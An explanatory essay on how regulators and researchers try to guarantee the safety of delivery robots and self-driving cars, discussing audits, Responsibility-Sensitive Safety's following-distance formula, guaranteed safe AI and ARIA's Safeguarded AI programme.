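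Neither European machinery law nor the UN regulation on automated driving fully covers delivery robots on public streets. The Machinery Regulation does not cover traffic risks on public roads, and UN expert groups have concluded only that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future (GlobalAutoRegs). A city that wants to know whether such a robot will stop for a child may have to rely on national rules.

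### Can an audit find an unsafe robot?

Regulators have good reasons to examine the maker's process. A fixed list of tests would be incomplete, and makers could tune their software to pass it. A pass would apply only to the version tested, whereas a company with sound procedures can check each new version itself. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use. Rules written for laser scanners might be useless for a car that relies on cameras. Richard Damm, who chaired the working party behind the rules, told AFP that the rules were "not a compromise on safety".

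Such duties would have helped in Tempe, because an auditor would have found within a few days that Uber had no safety plan and that its supervision was lax, even without understanding the software.

Waymo is a harder case for regulators because the software release that made its cars drive past school buses had gone through an approval process that, judging by the crash record, usually works well. An auditor can check that engineers reviewed a change, but may be no better than the engineers at noticing what else it affects. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, accordingly calls the UN rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

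Authorities can reduce this risk by running tests that the maker has not seen and by checking the safety case against what happens on the road. Reports required under the UN rules could provide part of that evidence, but their usefulness depends largely on which events makers must report. The violations in Austin caused no collisions, and Waymo linked only some of them to its software fault. If makers report only crashes, or only faults they have identified themselves, an authority could receive a complete set of documents and still miss the problem. For cases like this, the wording of the draft guidance's section on "reportable occurrences" will matter more than another audit of the maker's procedures.

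## Proposals to check each action against outside rules

Under European machinery law and the UN regulation, people judge a robot's design and its maker. Tikhanychev proposes that the robot also check every action before carrying it out, against rules that its own learning cannot change. He only sketches this check, but in 2017 researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance subsidiary, had already written such a rule for cars, in a form that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. A later idea, guaranteed safe AI, is to prove in advance that a controller keeps the risk of harm below a stated limit.

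### Internal limits, external limits and a shared store of rules

Tikhanychev treats choosing an action as a search for the one that best serves the robot's goal within a set of limits. The limits he calls "internal" depend on the machine itself, so developers can calculate them in advance. One example is the minimum turning radius. A robot that turns at speed v in a circle of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If its wheels slip when this acceleration exceeds 2 metres per second squared, the radius must be at least 2 metres at 2 metres per second, and at least half a metre at 1 metre per second.

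"External" limits depend on who else is there, so the robot has to form them on the spot. They include who gives way when two paths cross and how robots move in a group. Tikhanychev expects external limits to do most of the work, because developers can calculate internal ones only for simple, familiar situations. The robot then repeats one cycle:

1. It lists the actions it could take next.
2. It predicts the result of each, including how others would react.
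3. It discards every action whose result breaks a rule.
4. It carries out the best of those that remain.

Robots would get rules for familiar situations from a shared online store. If the store had no rule for a situation, the robot would automatically request one, and an outside group would decide what the rule should be. A rule requested by one robot could then protect all the others, whoever made them, whereas Waymo's school-bus fix reached only Waymo's cars.

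The new rule would come too late for the robot that requested it, so that robot still needs a safe fallback action. Looking up an existing rule also takes time. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre if the reply takes half a second, and it may have no connection. It could carry a copy of the rules, but two robots with different editions may each calculate that the other has to give way.

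The robot also has to recognise which situation it is in. A rule about school buses does not help if a remote agent misidentifies the bus, as happened in Austin. Tikhanychev wants the store to serve robots of every owner and purpose, including weapons, but opposing armies are unlikely to share one.

### Four robots at a crossing

Suppose four delivery robots reach the crossing of two narrow hospital corridors at the same moment, one from each side, each with another robot close behind it. Three sensible rules can leave them with no permitted action.

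| Possible move | Why the robot discards it |
|---|---|
| Straight on, left or right | It must give way to the robot on its right |
| Wait | The corridor is a fire route, and nothing may stand in it |
| Reverse | It must not back towards a robot behind it |

Dropping the fire-route rule would let the robots wait, but all four would then wait for ever, which engineers call a deadlock. Tikhanychev warns that the permitted directions may shrink to nothing or exclude one another, and that the decision must then rest on rules of mutual behaviour because nobody can strictly calculate it. This leaves the hardest case to rules that nobody has written yet. A tie-break such as "the lowest serial number goes first" would free the four robots if they can exchange numbers, but it would not cover an encounter with a nurse pushing a trolley.

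A robot can also run out of permitted moves because it is going too fast. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse robot described earlier needs 1.4 metres to stop. If it predicts only a tenth of a second ahead, it will predict no collision when it is 1.3 metres from a person, because it will travel only 20 centimetres in that time. By the time it predicts a collision, no command can prevent it. The Simplex architecture avoids this by accepting only recoverable states, but Tikhanychev does not specify how far ahead his robot should predict.

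### How prediction grows

Looking further ahead quickly becomes impossible if the robot considers every combination of moves. Ten robots with five possible moves each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations in a single step. A computer that evaluates a billion combinations per second can check them in a hundredth of a second, but it needs about 26 hours for two steps and more than 29,000 years for three. Real robots have far more than five options, since they choose from a continuous range of speeds and angles.

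Tikhanychev acknowledges this "combinatorial explosion" but says that known mathematical methods can reduce the size of the problem. He does not try any of them, and his paper reports no experiment or simulation. His claim is still reasonable. If each robot considers only its three nearest neighbours, there are 625 combinations for one step and 244 million for three, which take about a quarter of a second to check. But the robot may then overlook a fast vehicle that is further away.

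Considering the other nine robots one at a time takes even less computation, with 225 pairs of moves to check per step. In general this is unsafe, because a move that avoids one robot may lead into another. Mobileye's researchers chose their rules so that checking one car at a time would be enough.

### A following distance that a computer can check

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start by giving up on a guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that situation is to stay in the car park. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It is a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable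 care not to harm others, and it has five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars in the same lane, the first rule becomes a minimum distance. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes with a deceleration B. The rear car accelerates at a rate a until it responds, and then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. The safe distance is

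d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it responds and 34.0 metres while braking. The front car covers 14.1 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 28 metres.

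If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car never reverses or brakes harder than B.

These rules always leave the car a permitted move in its lane. Each neighbour only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others. If three neighbours limit its acceleration to 2, 0 and −4, the car brakes at 4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that under a plausible extra rule, that a car must also speed up whenever someone approaches fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. They therefore make the car behind responsible for braking.

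### What the formula assumes about everyone else

The guarantee depends on B, the hardest the front car can brake, which the rear car cannot know. The Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the front car brakes that hard when the rear car has allowed for only 8, the rear car could hit it at up to about 13 km/h. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly removes this risk but raises the safe distance from 28 to 42 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the values.

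*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the mathematics with a theorem prover, confirming that the same-lane rule prevents collisions, and translates the verified model into a program in a way that preserves the proof. In simulation, monitors measure how well the cars' movements agree with the model, and any counterexample goes back to the people working on the proof. This is good evidence that the formula follows from its assumptions, but it cannot show how hard real drivers brake. To address this, one of several calibration studies and extensions listed in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares the model with recordings of human driving.

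The rules about right of way and reckless driving are less precise than the distance formula. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye's team never wrote the rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive what follows from them. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. This would help answer questions such as what a car must do when two drivers each wave the other through.

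The promise of no accidents also depends on everyone following the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, offers its guarantees only if all road users comply. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can ensure absolute safety by itself. It claims only that, in mixed traffic, methods of this kind can keep a car from causing a collision in the next one or two seconds.

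Faulty sensing is a more serious problem, because the formula needs the true distance and speeds. Uber's software in Tempe had no usable prediction of the pedestrian's path, and applying a rule to its wrong prediction might not have led to any correction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object. If each makes a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours and the mistakes are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. They argue that engineers could establish this with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. The argument depends on the assumption of independence, which Butler and Finelli criticised for aircraft software. Heavy rain, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once.

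Some people will object that a rule about blame does little for the victim. A car can injure a pedestrian and still be faultless under RSS, as the Cruise car might have been at its first impact in San Francisco. A company that sells driving systems also has an interest in how the rules assign blame. Proponents can fairly answer that human drivers make similar assumptions about one another, and that a car that expected the worst from everyone could not drive at all. The fifth rule also requires the car to prevent accidents that others would cause, if it can do so safely.

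### Guaranteed safe AI

RSS deals with one kind of machine. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods for AI systems in general, with three components:

- A world model describes how the system and its surroundings can behave. For the robot waiter, it might allow people to walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and the floor to be wet.
- A safety specification defines what counts as acceptable, such as hitting a person less than once in a million deliveries.
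- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The check should produce a number, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Nobody can model the whole world, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that the model only has to cover effects relevant to the specification. For example, a robot waiter's model can leave out the menu. Where the model's builders are unsure, they should, if feasible, include more possibilities than will really occur.

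This kind of caution can make a robot useless. If the model allows a person to walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, after two seconds that person could be anywhere in a circle of 28 square metres. The circles around a dozen diners would fill a large restaurant, so the robot waiter could not prove any route safe that far ahead. A less cautious model would let the robot move but might leave out movements that people actually make.

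The effect on the guarantee is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation in any hour is at most ε as long as the world model holds, and the chance that reality departs from the model in that hour is δ. Then

actual risk per hour ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in ten thousand, the actual risk may be as high as about one in ten thousand, and improving the proof will not change that. The verifier cannot calculate δ. Showing that δ is below one in a million takes three million hours of observation without a departure from the model, by the formula used for Waymo's miles.

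When developers replace a robot's controller, rerunning the proof may not be enough. They may also have to revalidate any world model that includes people, because it has the same weakness that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe in simulators. A simulator may predict one driving program's accident rate very accurately and still be wrong about the next, because the new program may do something odd that confuses people in a way nobody has recorded.

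Conflicting rules cause less trouble here because engineers find them before the robot moves. If no controller can satisfy every rule, the search for a proof fails and the engineers have to change something. The proof is also completed in advance, so it need not slow the robot down. While the robot runs, though, something still has to check that the world model matches what the sensors detect. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann includes such monitoring among the tools she wants researchers to build.

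### ARIA's programme by late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is spending £59 million on this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and should end in 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

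In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Seven months later, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme meant to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

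ARIA's later decision to drop its planned second call for projects in which software controls physical processes mattered more for robots. Existing projects could finish, but ARIA turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, announces eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. It also describes an earlier project on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA was still building and testing its main product, an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the projects on the underlying theory had closed by September 2026 and at least eleven were still running. Ammann's plan mentions robots among people only as one item in a long list of possible applications.

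ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains that proofs suit this field because a network attacker can only send a computer bits, so engineers can in principle describe everything that might arrive. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used proofs to protect vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the systems withstood determined hacking attempts. Robots need this protection too, but it does not help them detect a pedestrian. Engineers cannot describe everything a robot might meet on a street, so success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can build a good enough world model for a robot.

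It could still greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The call cites a test in which AI models had to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove that the programs met them. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in another setting and 27 per cent in a third. ARIA argues that nobody has to trust the AI, because a small checking program can confirm a proof however it was found. This is convincing for the proof itself, but Ammann acknowledges that people then have to examine the specifications and assumptions all the more carefully, since everything else depends on them.

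ARIA plans to test these assumptions in eight-week cycles. Teams will build and verify software for six weeks, and an independent team will then spend a week trying to break it. This is because, according to the call, the specification may be incomplete and the list of threats may omit real ones. For a robot, the attackers would have to look for situations that its world model leaves out.

### Rules that should sometimes give way

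Breaking a rule is sometimes safer than following it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying it layer by layer. The lowest layer handles reactions, such as holding a steady speed. The middle layer contains explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light. The top layer contains general principles for situations that the rules do not cover or in which they conflict.

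At the hospital crossing, the rule layer would find no permitted move, and the principles might let one robot stand in the fire route for a few seconds. With this division, engineers know where to put that decision, but somebody still has to rank the principles. Waymo's school-bus fault shows the danger of a wrong ranking. Fisher and colleagues explicitly leave open what makes a decision good and focus on the technical side.

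An assessor also needs to know why a robot broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the only way to avoid a crash. The first car has a fault, but the second may be working as intended. Software with explicit rules can record which reason applied, but a single network that turns images into steering commands leaves no such record. Whether the second car is allowed to speed can also depend on the country. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not permit drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation.

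### Who writes the rules

Regulators already have many written standards, but Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that nobody could turn them into specifications for a checking tool. Language models may make this translation easier, as they have for robots that interpret written rules, but people would still have to check that the formal version has the same meaning as the standard.

Tikhanychev leaves the rules to a group but does not specify who belongs to it. Ammann wants the people whom a system affects to deliberate on acceptable risks, using mathematical methods for bargaining between their preferences. She lists this among the programme's open challenges. Such deliberation would be slow, but it is better suited to limits that stay in force for years than to rules that a robot requests in the middle of a crossing.

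Even the following-distance formula involves such a choice. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 15 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,640 cars an hour if everyone assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. That falls to about 1,570 if they assume 9, and to 1,150 if they assume the car in front can stop instantly. A theorem prover can confirm the safe distance for each assumption, but a city still has to decide how much traffic to give up for extra safety.
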